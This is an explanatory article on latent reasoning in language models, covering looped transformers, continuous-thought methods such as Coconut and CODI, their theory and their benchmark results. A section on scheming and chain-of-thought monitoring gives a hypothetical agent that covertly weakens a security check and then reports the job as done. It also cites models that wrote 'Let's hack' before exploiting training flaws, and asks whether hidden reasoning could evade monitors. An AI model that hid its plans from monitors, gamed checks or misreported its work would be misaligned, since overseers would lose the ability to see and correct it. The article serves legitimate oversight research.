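# Latent and continuous reasoning in language models: architectures that think without writing out each step

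## How models reason in text, and what latent reasoning changes

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model carries out in its internal numerical states, without writing the steps as text. Most language models in use in 2026 write a chain of thought (CoT) before answering a hard question. It consists of intermediate steps in more or less ordinary language, and each step becomes input for the next. Developers have come to rely on reading the chain of thought to find out why a model went wrong and to catch models that misbehave. Models that reason latently may be cheaper to run or more capable, but they leave developers less text to read.

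### Layers, passes and tokens

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large model typically has a vocabulary of around a hundred thousand tokens. For each input token, the model holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, which may have thousands of entries; *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,560 as its example. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers.

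Nearly all leading models are transformers. In each transformer layer, attention compares the current token's hidden state with stored summaries of the earlier ones and mixes in the contents of those that match. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The software then appends the token to the text and starts the next pass, so a thousand-word answer takes well over a thousand passes.

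The number of layers limits how much a model can do in one pass. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 94 layers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts five operations per layer that must happen one after another, which makes 470 for the whole pass. Longer input does not raise that number, because information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, but never down. At the newest token, layer 20 can use what layer 19 produced for earlier tokens, but layer 1 cannot use what layer 94 produced. A chain of computation that stays inside the hidden states therefore eventually runs out of layers.

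Only the sampled token passes from the top of the network in one pass to the bottom in the next, carrying a result with it. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes the chain of thought as a transformer's working memory. At first, users elicited chains of thought by prompting models to work step by step, which improved the answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mainly with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and puts no direct pressure on the wording of the steps.

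### A twelve-step lookup

Suppose each numbered box in a table holds a slip with the number of another box, and the task is to find where you end up if you start at box 7 and follow the slips twelve times. Each lookup depends on the one before it. Suppose also that a model can do four dependent lookups in one forward pass, and that each box number is a single token.

If the model must answer at once, it has one pass, which reaches only the fourth of the twelve boxes, and it has to guess the rest. If it may write first, the first pass reaches the fourth box and writes its number, say 31. The second pass starts from 31, reaches the eighth box and writes 58. The third starts from 58, reaches the twelfth box and writes the answer. So the model needs at least two written intermediate results. For *n* dependent steps at *k* steps per pass, the minimum is ⌈*n*/*k*⌉ − 1, here ⌈12/4⌉ − 1 = 2. Writing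 two dots instead of 31 and 58 would give the model extra passes but no progress, because a dot doesn't record where the next pass should resume.

The arithmetic assumes that the model can do at most four lookups, however it uses its layers. A network with enough spare capacity could compute where two steps lead from every box at once, then combine pairs of those results to cover four steps, and pairs of those to cover eight. A fourth round would cover all twelve lookups. Some real problems allow such shortcuts and others apparently do not, so it is hard to say from first principles how much a model must write for a given planning task.

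Small trained networks behave somewhat like the toy. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained networks with under a million parameters that apply one block of layers repeatedly. On a task that required following connections through a graph, accuracy stayed at chance until the number of repetitions matched the number of hops, then jumped to near-perfect. The threshold is largely a result of the design, because Chen restricted attention so that information could cross only one connection per repetition. Accuracy climbed gradually on nested logic and on relations described in plain text, where no such restriction applied.

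### Two directions for feeding states back

Latent designs give the model another way to feed a result back into its lowest layers, and this feedback can run in either of two directions.

One direction is through the layers, for a single token. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it emits anything, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and so is in effect a 44-layer model with no additional weights. The other direction is from one token to the next. The model takes the hidden state at the top of the stack, called a continuous thought, and feeds it in as the next input in place of a token.

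Both can solve the box problem with nothing on the page except the answer:

| Design | How it gets to the twelfth box | Intermediate results in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | It stops at the fourth box and guesses | None |
| Written chain of thought | Three passes | 31 and 58 |
| Continuous thoughts | Three passes, with two vectors fed back | None |
| Looped transformer | One pass that applies the layers three times | None |

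Much of the literature labels these directions "vertical" (through the layers) and "horizontal" (along the sequence). The survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the whole field this way. But the meaning of "horizontal" varies between papers. In the 2026 experiments with repeated blocks, written chains of thought also count as horizontal, because they too lengthen the sequence. Zhu and colleagues use the term for any memory that a model carries along a long text, including the compressed running state that some architectures keep instead of a full record.

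The direction affects how long the hidden part of the reasoning can get. This length is usually measured by opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computations a model can perform without passing through something interpretable, such as text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives the rule for each design. A model that reasons in written language has the opaque depth of a single forward pass, however much it writes, because every token interrupts the chain. With continuous thoughts, the depth is that of one pass multiplied by the number of thoughts in a row. With loops, it is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. Loops therefore limit the depth, at least in the standard design, because they pass no more state from one token to the next than ordinary transformers do, as *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*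 points out. A chain of vectors along the sequence, however, can keep growing through an entire response.

### The families of designs

Continuous-thought models, of which Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") is the standard example, replace some or all of the written steps with vectors fed from one position to the next. Looped transformers repeat a block of layers for each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents one that can repeat its block any number of times at inference. Variable-depth models let the number of repetitions differ between tokens, so that a hard token gets more computation than an easy one. Text diffusion models start with a passage of blanks or noise and refine all of it together over many steps. Sentence-level models predict a single vector for the next sentence and then turn it into words.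 Reinforcement learning over latent states, which trains a model's hidden steps by rewarding the answers they lead to, applies across these families.

Latent reasoning is attractive partly for its efficiency. Words such as "so" and "the" keep a sentence grammatical but do no reasoning, yet the model still uses tokens on them, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues observe. Sampling also forces a choice. Once the model has written 31, every later pass has to work from 31, and whatever else the hidden state held about rival candidates has no direct way into the next pass's early layers. The drawback is in training, which is ordinarily fast because a transformer can process every position of a text at the same time. A model that needs the finished hidden state of one position before it can start on the next loses that advantage. *13 Arguments* lists this among the reasons that developers had stayed with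 written reasoning, along with the commercial value of reasoning that customers can inspect.

### Several things people mean by "neuralese"

In public discussion, people usually call long hidden reasoning "neuralese", but the meaning of the word has changed. According to *Neuralese Recurrence* (Langtree, 2026), it first described numeric messages that cooperating AI agents had invented to communicate, which researchers needed a translator to read. People later applied it to the inner workings of a single model, partly because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI.

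*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* distinguishes the current senses of "neuralese". In the loosest sense, every transformer already uses neuralese, because its layers pass along numbers that nobody can easily read. A stricter, categorical sense covers any design that feeds states back in a form other than natural language. A threshold sense covers only models that can take more than some number of serial steps between one readable output and the next. Some people use the word for a model whose reasoning a monitor can no longer follow.

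The categorical and threshold senses of neuralese can classify the same model differently. *13 Arguments* sets the threshold at 10,000 serial operations without a human-readable step, down from the 100,000 proposed by the researcher Fabien Roger. At 470 operations per pass, a model the size of Qwen3-235B-A22B would have to run its whole stack 22 times per token to cross the 10,000 threshold, but two loops would already be neuralese in the categorical sense. Much of the September 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses looping, depended on which sense the speaker meant. Hashim (2026) explains the reported looping for general readers in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Under the threshold definition, a written chain of thought that drifts into a private dialect does not count as neuralese, though it might be just as hard to read.

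### Scheming, monitoring and the claim under test

A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers do not intend while appearing to share their goals. For example, a coding agent would be scheming if it quietly weakened a security check because it expected the weakness to be useful later, then reported the job as done. Weakening the check by mistake would not count as scheming.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is one way of catching this. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and other relevant information, then flags anything suspicious so that developers can block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. Monitoring has worked in practice. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training environment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*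 (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, lists scheming among the behaviours that monitoring has revealed.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for these successes. A model may write its plans down because it cannot carry them out otherwise, as with the boxes. Or it may just have a habit of thinking aloud, which it could drop if, for instance, it learned that someone was reading. Both help a monitor today, but only necessity offers much assurance against a model that is trying to hide its plans, and it is unclear how much each has contributed to the successes so far.

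The claim under test is that long planning needs written steps, so a scheming model would leave readable traces. Latent reasoning bears on the first part of this claim because a model that can take twelve steps in its hidden states doesn't need to write down the intermediate ones.

The first kind of evidence is proofs of what a network of fixed depth can and cannot compute without writing. They do not settle whether scheming exceeds that limit. Next come training experiments on continuous thoughts, reinforcement learning over latent states, loops, variable depth, and diffusion and sentence-level models. These show what networks learn in practice, though often at small scale and on artificial problems. A latent model may do better merely because it gets more computation, so comparisons at equal computation are needed to tell whether latent reasoning itself helps. Interpretability studies then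 look inside trained models for the hidden counterparts of 31 and 58, and try to find out whether a person could recover them.

Depth calculations use only the architecture and give an upper limit on hidden reasoning, which a given model may not come close to reaching. Tests on released models measure what those models can do when they must answer without writing out their reasoning, but the testers usually have no access to the design behind the result. Developers' statements are the least reliable of the three because the companies have an interest in how the public reacts, though for closed models they are often the only source on the architecture.

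## Theory: text as a bottleneck between reasoning steps

A model that reasons in text reduces its internal state to one token after each forward pass. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, that token carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, and only when all tokens were equally likely. The hidden state might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. It could then hold about 3,700 times as much information as the token.

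That ratio overstates what the model loses by writing. The 65,536 bits are storage space, and no network can use all of them reliably. Many intermediate results are also small. Naming one of a hundred numbered boxes takes 6.6 bits, so in the lookup puzzle one token can easily hold the result that the next pass needs. A search that must track many boxes at once needs more space. Recording an arbitrary subset of 1,000 boxes takes 1,000 bits, which is at least 57 tokens but less than a sixtieth of one hidden state's storage.

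Attention matters more because it lets later positions read stored summaries of earlier hidden states. Continuous information can therefore bypass the token, but it can only move up through the layers. If a rival candidate emerges at layer 60 of a 94-layer model, later positions can use it from layer 61 on, which leaves 34 layers. Information can return to the first layer only through the sampled token, a narrow channel that limits computations needing more dependent steps than the remaining layers can perform.

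*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a man who pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Earlier experiments on the open model Gemma2-9B found that its shallow layers represent "bank" as a mixture of riverbank and money bank, and that only deeper layers settle on the riverbank. At later words in the conversation, the shallow layers still have no access to the settled meaning. A model asked whether the bank is likely to have an ATM can then fall back on the usual association and say yes. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

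Looping a model's layers does not remove the restriction. If a model must update a running state with every new word, and each update depends on the last, each new version of the state has to sit higher in the stack of layers than the one before. According to Mozer and colleagues, looping makes the stack taller, but the state still eventually runs out of layers. Tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires later positions to wait for results from earlier ones, which means giving up fast parallel training.

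### What written steps add

Theorists ask which problems a transformer could solve if its weights were ideal, and how many steps it would need as the input length *n* grows. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results limit transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps to problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can take majority votes and the number of gates grows only polynomially with *n*. If some widely believed but unproved conjectures hold, TC⁰ excludes two simple tasks, which are tracking the state of a finite-state machine through a long input and deciding whether a directed path connects two points in a graph.

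Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the picture changes with the length of the chain:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n*; directed paths probably remain out of reach |
| About *n* | Every finite-state machine, and possibly more |
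| About *n*² | Directed paths in a graph |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

To show what the longer chains can do, Merrill and Sabharwal had the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. The tokens record the machine's state and the movements of its read head, and the transformer uses attention to reconstruct the contents of the machine's memory from them. With *t* written steps, a transformer can do at least what a Turing machine can do in time *t*, and at most what one can do with memory proportional to *t* + log *n*, where *n* is the input length. A logarithmic chain seems to help little, since they found no concrete problem on which it would help.

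The constructions use an idealised model in which numerical precision grows with log *n*, attention either ignores a token or averages exactly over the ones it selects, positions cannot attend to themselves, and the normalisation step differs slightly from the usual one. The limits on what short chains can do hold even without the last three assumptions. The results also apply to chains of arbitrary symbols, since none of them requires the tokens to be human-readable.

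These limits are also a weaker guide to real models than they seem, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without end. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can handle both finite-state machines and graph connectivity. The base-two logarithm of a million is about 20, so if each doubling of the input takes a few layers, a network with a hundred layers might cover any input it is likely to see. Other problems appear to have no such shortcut. An example is deciding whether a set of Horn clauses (a type of if-then rule) can all be true together, which is among the hardest problems in P. No theorem establishes whether planning a deception is more like the first kind of problem or the second.

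### Replacing written steps with loops or vectors

If written steps add power by giving a model more rounds of computation, hidden rounds might do the same. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that a looped transformer can reproduce *m* steps of another transformer's chain of thought by running *m* loops. The looped model starts with the input followed by *m* dummy tokens, and a counter determines which one position it updates on each loop. Attention copies the result from the previous position, and the feed-forward network turns it into the vector for the token that the original model would have written. The whole chain is stored in hidden states, and only the answer needs to be written out.

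The theorem covers inputs of a fixed length and a model that always picks its most probable token. The looped model needs a constant number of extra layers and attention heads and a somewhat wider hidden state. It doesn't save computation, because every loop processes the full sequence again, while an ordinary model processes only one new token per step.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained small models on problems that call for depth:

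| Task | Few layers, no loops | Same layers, looped | Deeper model, no loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% (1 layer) | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| Following 32 links through a sequence | 49.0% (1 layer) | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Synthetic grade-school maths | 24.5% (1 layer) | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

On these tasks, extra passes through the same weights did nearly as well as extra weights. With ordinary language the results were mixed. A 12-layer model looped twice scored 34.3% on maths word problems, against 29.3% for a 24-layer model with a billion parameters that used the same amount of computation. The looped model was worse at predicting the next token and at answering factual questions from memory. A variant that looped only the middle layers scored 28.3% on the maths problems, so the gain depended on the arrangement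 of the loops.

Writing out a chain of thought one step at a time also wastes much of what a hidden state can do. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe a reasoning problem as a graph in which each node combines earlier results. In their constructions, a written chain computes one node per step, so its length grows with the size of the graph. A latent model can compute all the nodes at the same level together, so it needs only as many rounds as the graph is deep. For example, adding 64 numbers in pairs takes 63 additions but only six levels. When the number of steps is limited to a power of log *n*, latent models are strictly more powerful if a standard conjecture about circuits holds.

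This comparison counts rounds, not total work. The latent model may grow wider as the problem gets larger, and each loop processes the full sequence again. Xu and Sato defend counting rounds by arguing that modern parallel hardware makes the waiting time similar. In their small experiments, looped models usually needed far fewer rounds. On evaluating arithmetic expressions, four loops reached 99.4% accuracy, while 64 written steps reached 82.5%. Written steps sometimes scored higher when there were enough of them. On computing the edit distance between two strings, 64 written steps reached 94.8%, while eight loops, the most tested, reached 90.7%.

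A continuous thought can use its width in a similar way. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the prompt lists the edges of a directed graph and the model must decide which of two points can be reached from a given start. They proved that a transformer with only two layers can solve this with *D* continuous thoughts, where *D* is the length of the longest shortest path between two points. Each thought vector is a superposition that encodes several branches of the search at once, and each step extends all of them by one edge. A sampled token names only one point, so a written search must pick a branch and may have to backtrack. The best known method that writes out its reasoning needs on the order of *n*² steps for a graph with *n* points.

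Nobody has shown that *n*² steps are necessary, so the gap may shrink. The proof also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the hidden state, at right angles to all the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. A model with 4,096 dimensions and 200,000 tokens has too few, so its directions must overlap, and a sum of many points would blur. The researchers did find superposition in a trained two-layer model, even though they had trained it only on the best path, without training it to keep other branches open. It also outperformed a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps.

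Zhou and Lu (2026) combine loops and text in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*. They start with a transformer that simulates a Turing machine by writing a token for each step of an intermediate machine. They then fold *L* of those steps into *L* loops, so the model writes only every *L*-th state. This reduces both the number of written tokens and the stretch of text the model must look back over by a factor of *L*.

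Each of these tokens still carries only a few bits. The machine's memory sits in the stored summaries of earlier positions, and each loop reads the summaries that the same loop wrote earlier. A token therefore needs to encode only the machine's current state and what it has just recorded. The number of visible tokens can greatly understate the serial computation behind them, although a reader would still see a checkpoint every *L* steps, written in machine symbols rather than sentences. Zhou and Lu assume that the stored summaries already hold the right entries before the model starts, and they ran no experiments.

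### The case for writing steps down

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that the narrow channel of text also helps, because it removes small errors. Suppose the model should write 31, and some noise in its hidden state lowers the score for 31 a little. If 31 still has the highest score, the model still writes 31, and the noise doesn't reach the next step. A continuous thought passes the noise to the next step along with the result.

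For latent reasoning, they give the expected squared error after *M* steps as

(1 − *L*²ᴹ) / (1 − *L*²) · *d*σ²,

where *d* is the number of dimensions, σ² is the variance of the fresh noise in each dimension at every step, and *L* here is the most by which one step can stretch a difference between two states. The outcome depends heavily on *L*. If each step stretches differences by a factor of 1.2, the error after six steps is about 18 times the noise from one step, and after 50 steps it is nearly 190 million times. If each step shrinks them to 0.8, the error levels off below 2.8 times, however long the chain. The formula is also really an upper bound, since *L* is a maximum. It gives latent models a reason to learn steps that damp errors, and falls short of showing that long latent chains must fail.

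The paper's experiments partly support this. Zou and colleagues added random noise to small GPT-2 models solving grade-school maths problems. The model that wrote its steps kept its accuracy until the noise passed a threshold, while the latent model got worse from the start. But they added noise to the latent model's hidden states, and to the writing model only just before the output, where choosing a token filters it out most easily. Writing also doesn't protect against large errors. If noise makes 32 the top choice, the model writes the wrong number and later steps build on it.

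Written steps also resemble the worked solutions in the model's training text, which provide a known next token to learn from at each step. Nobody can supply the correct hidden vector for a latent reasoning step. Zou and colleagues claim to prove that latent models therefore need a curriculum, a schedule that replaces written steps with hidden ones a few at a time. Their theorem assumes that without a curriculum, the model learns from hidden states worse than an expert's, and concludes that the model ends up worse than the expert. It doesn't rule out that another training method could find good states.

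A written result is also easy to reuse. It enters at the first layer of the network, so every layer at every later position can use it. In Zhou and Lu's construction, each loop can read only what the same loop stored earlier, so they had to arrange the simulated machine's memory carefully to make each value available where the model would need it. A person, a calculator or another model can also use a written result more easily than a vector that only one network can interpret.

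Sampling also gives a model a source of randomness. Some counting problems appear too hard to solve exactly but can be approximated by repeated random trials. Xu and Sato proved that a model that writes out its reasoning can make such estimates by sampling its intermediate tokens. A latent model whose hidden steps involve no randomness cannot match this guarantee if, as Xu and Sato assume without proof, some of these problems cannot be approximated efficiently without randomness. The result does not cover latent models that draw random numbers during their hidden steps.

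### From possible weights to learned weights

Most of these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might still never find them. Parity is a standard example. The input is a string of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of *k* of them at secret positions. A small network can represent the solution. But if the training data gives only the final answers, a broad class of gradient-based training methods does no better than guessing unless the amount of data or the number of updates grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. With the intermediate products written out, even a one-layer transformer can learn the task efficiently.

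Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a model can learn parity this way and then stop writing out the steps. With *k* = 16, multiplying the secret values in pairs gives eight products, then four, then two and finally the answer. Training starts with all of these visible. The next stage blanks out the eight products, so the network's first layer has to compute them internally, and later stages blank out the four and then the two. After log₂ 16 = 4 stages, the model produces the answer in one forward pass. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with *n*.

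The test used a four-layer network with 30 inputs and 16 secret positions. The error jumped each time a level of written steps disappeared, then fell back to near zero, and the final accuracy was 100%. At each layer, attention had settled on the two values that the layer had to multiply. The written steps had helped the network learn a computation that it could then do internally.

The setting gives the network a lot of help. Huang and colleagues trained only the attention weights and rounded them to whole numbers after every update. They fixed in advance which layer handles which level, restricted attention to match, and used a function designed to multiply pairs. Ordinary reasoning rarely comes with a tree that shows which steps to remove first. Huang and colleagues say large models would need some rule of thumb for dividing up the work.

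Zhou and Lu raise a related difficulty with their own construction. Standard training teaches a model to predict the next token, so if the text shows only every *L*-th state, training does not directly correct the states in between. They conjecture that such hidden computation would be hard to learn from ordinary pretraining, and harder as *L* grows, and they suggest supervising only selected checkpoints. The proofs do not show how much data that would take in a model with billions of parameters, or whether a model trained on ordinary text would learn long hidden computations.

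## Experiments that feed continuous vectors back in place of tokens

Most experiments with continuous thoughts build on Coconut, which researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego introduced in December 2024 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to use hidden states in place of written reasoning steps. Later designs have scored higher than Coconut, and researchers now use it mainly as a baseline.

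### Coconut

A marker after the question switches Coconut into latent mode, where the final-layer hidden state at each step becomes the next input. A closing marker returns the model to ordinary text. Hao and colleagues fixed the number of latent steps in advance for each dataset, because a classifier that chose when to stop worked only about as well.

The researchers trained the model with a curriculum that removed the written steps gradually. For a solution with three steps, the model first trains on the full text. In the next stage, continuous thoughts replace step one, and the model learns to write steps two and three and the answer. Then thoughts replace step two as well, and finally step three. Only the remaining text counts towards the training loss, so a thought only has to make the rest of the solution easier to predict and doesn't have to encode the step it replaced. Training on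 a solution with *n* thoughts takes *n* + 1 sequential forward passes.

The tasks were grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA, built from invented categories and rules about which belongs to which. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues created, has more dead-end branches. In all three tasks, six thoughts replaced the written solution.

| How GPT-2 was trained | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
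|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same curriculum, meaningless "pause" tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same curriculum, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts without the curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On maths, Coconut doubled the answer-only score but fell nine points short of written reasoning, though it used about 8 tokens compared with 25 for the written solutions. On ProsQA, it beat written reasoning by nearly 20 points. The model that wrote its steps often reached a dead end and then invented a rule so it could continue. Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's success to a kind of breadth-first search, in which one thought keeps several branches under consideration. In one puzzle, when they made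 the model switch to text after one thought, it favoured one branch with probability 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch.

The lower rows of the table weaken that explanation. The same curriculum without thoughts reached 95.5% on ProsQA, so nearly all of the gain came from training on written steps that were then removed. An older method that deletes the written chain token by token, and also uses no thoughts, scored 98.2%. The curriculum apparently taught GPT-2 to do this search inside ordinary forward passes, much as the small parity networks learned to work without their written products. The thoughts did help on maths, where Coconut scored ten points more than the version with pause tokens. Without the curriculum, however, training with thoughts was no better than training on answers alone, and on ProntoQA it was far worse.

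### Learning from a model that has read the written chain

In Coconut's curriculum, if the model forgets something when a step is removed, the later stages build on the error. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stages with self-distillation, in which one network is both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write the reasoning chain and the answer, while the student receives only the question and runs six continuous thoughts before answering. A small added network adjusts each thought before it is fed back into the model.

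The two roles meet at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer itself. By then the teacher has read the whole written chain, and its hidden states at the colon reflect it. Training pushes the student's hidden states at that position, in every layer, towards the teacher's:

loss = α · teacher's text loss + β · student's answer loss + γ · distance between their hidden states,

where α, β and γ set the weight of each term. The teacher's states stay fixed in the distance term, so only the student moves. Shen and colleagues also removed the last written step from the training chains, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. When they left it in, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Dropping the distance term cut it to 24.5%.

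With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7%, almost matching the 44.1% for written chains, and used about a third as many reasoning tokens. The gap was wider on Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model from Meta, where CODI scored 55.6% and written reasoning scored 61.6%. On three other sets of maths problems, CODI scored slightly higher than written reasoning with GPT-2 but lower with Llama. CODI was still faster on Llama, answering in 0.27 seconds compared with 0.73 for a written chain.

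Shen and colleagues tested whether the thoughts were just a shorthand for the intermediate numbers. GPT-2 reached 34.0% accuracy when trained to write only those numbers, and 35.7% when trained to include the arithmetic signs between them. CODI did better than both, so its training taught it more than the intermediate results. Its accuracy peaked at six thoughts. Most of the problems needed no more steps than that, and longer chains are harder to train because the gradient from the answer has to pass back through every thought.

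### Compressed traces and normalizing flows

Another approach trains an encoder to compress a whole written chain of reasoning into a fixed number of vectors from which a decoder can rebuild the text. The language model then learns to produce those vectors from the question alone. But a question may have several equally good solutions, and training to minimise squared error pushes the model toward their average, which may not be a solution. This may be why one such method lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 55.8% to 32.7% across five programming benchmarks.

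That comparison comes from Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, who wanted the model to draw a thought at random, as it draws a token, with a known probability. Their method, NF-CoT, compresses each chain into 64 vectors *e*. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible transformation whose effect on probabilities is easy to compute, maps these to another 64 vectors *u*. The flow loses no information, but the new vectors are easier to predict one at a time. For each thought, the language model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ that depend on the question *q* and the earlier thoughts, and the software draws *u* from the matching normal distribution. The probability of the original vectors is then

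log *p*(*e* | *q*) = log *p*(*u* | *q*) + log |det *J*|,

where *J*, the Jacobian, describes how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around *e*. Training maximises this probability together with that of the correct answer text. When the model is in use, it samples *u* directly, and neither the encoder nor the flow runs. Knowing the probability of each thought also allows training on rewards.

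NF-CoT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 55.8% to 68.8%. Tu and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning on the same data for four of these benchmarks, where it averaged 67.5% and NF-CoT averaged 80.0%. NF-CoT's 64 vectors represented reasoning chains that averaged 385 tokens. Its closest rival, LaDiR, uses diffusion to refine the compressed chain over 30 rounds and took nearly twice as long to answer.

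An independent test in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. The paper, from Qualcomm, used NF-CoT as a baseline for its own looped design. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same four benchmarks, NF-CoT averaged 62.0%, below both fine-tuning on answers alone (62.7%) and fine-tuning on written reasoning (63.2%). It started answering after 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for written reasoning, but performed about as many arithmetic operations overall. The model size and training set-up differed, so this test doesn't refute the 8B result, but it suggests that the large gain depends on conditions that nobody has yet identified.

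In another experiment, Tu and colleagues added so much noise to the thoughts that their directions were almost unrelated to the original ones, yet accuracy on a coding benchmark fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. They concluded that the thoughts mostly determine which correct program the model writes. It remains unclear how much reasoning the thoughts carry.

### Mixing tokens instead of choosing one

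Large models are hard to convert to continuous thoughts. Small models often use the same table of vectors to read and write tokens, so a hidden state from the top layer roughly resembles a valid input, but models above about 7 billion parameters usually have separate tables. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) fed raw hidden states back into QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, without retraining it. The model solved none of the problems in a maths contest or a coding benchmark, and its output always ran to the length limit.

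One method needs no training. At each reasoning step, the model computes a probability *p*ₖ for every token *k* as usual. Instead of picking one token, the software feeds back a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, Σ *p*ₖ *e*ₖ, where *e*ₖ is the vector that represents token *k* at the first layer. In practice, the average covers only the 10 or 15 most likely tokens. If the model gives 60% to "multiply" and 40% to "divide", the next input lies between their embeddings, and the model might follow both lines of reasoning at once. After the reasoning ends, the model samples its answer in the normal way.

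On four maths and science benchmarks, soft thinking raised QwQ-32B's average from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened its correct solutions by 12%. Part of the gain came from a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for a set number of steps. On the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, QwQ-32B scored 76.9% with ordinary sampling, 73.3% with soft thinking but no Cold Stop, and 83.3% with both. Zhang and colleagues reported the best combination of stopping settings for each comparison, which favours their method.

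In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the mixtures at Baidu on eight maths, science and coding benchmarks. They let reasoning continue until the model's most likely token was the end marker.

| Model | Sampled tokens | Soft thinking | Soft thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
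| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

To see why the plain version did worse, they ran the model three times at each of nearly a million steps: on the mixture, on the most likely token alone, and on the second most likely token alone. The mixture led to almost the same predictions as the most likely token. The second most likely token affected the first few layers, but later layers suppressed its effect. Soft thinking therefore behaved much like always choosing the top token, which is known to make text repetitive. Adding random noise to the probabilities before mixing restored the variety of sampling and scored about one point or less above ordinary sampling. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) builds on similar noisy mixtures to train with rewards.

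Wu and colleagues blame pretraining, which gives a model only one token at each position and so never teaches it to follow two lines of thought at once. That would explain why nobody has obtained parallel reasoning from a large model just by changing its input.

### What six thoughts can stand for

Coconut and CODI replaced written solutions of about 25 tokens, and NF-CoT's chains averaged 385. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B wrote about 6,500 tokens for each maths and science problem it solved. Compressing a few lines of arithmetic therefore doesn't show that a method could compress several pages of trial and error, and CODI's results suggest that simply adding more latent thoughts would not be enough. For *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers have since trained both Coconut and CODI on a model with 4 billion parameters to study what the thoughts do, but that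 model is still small.

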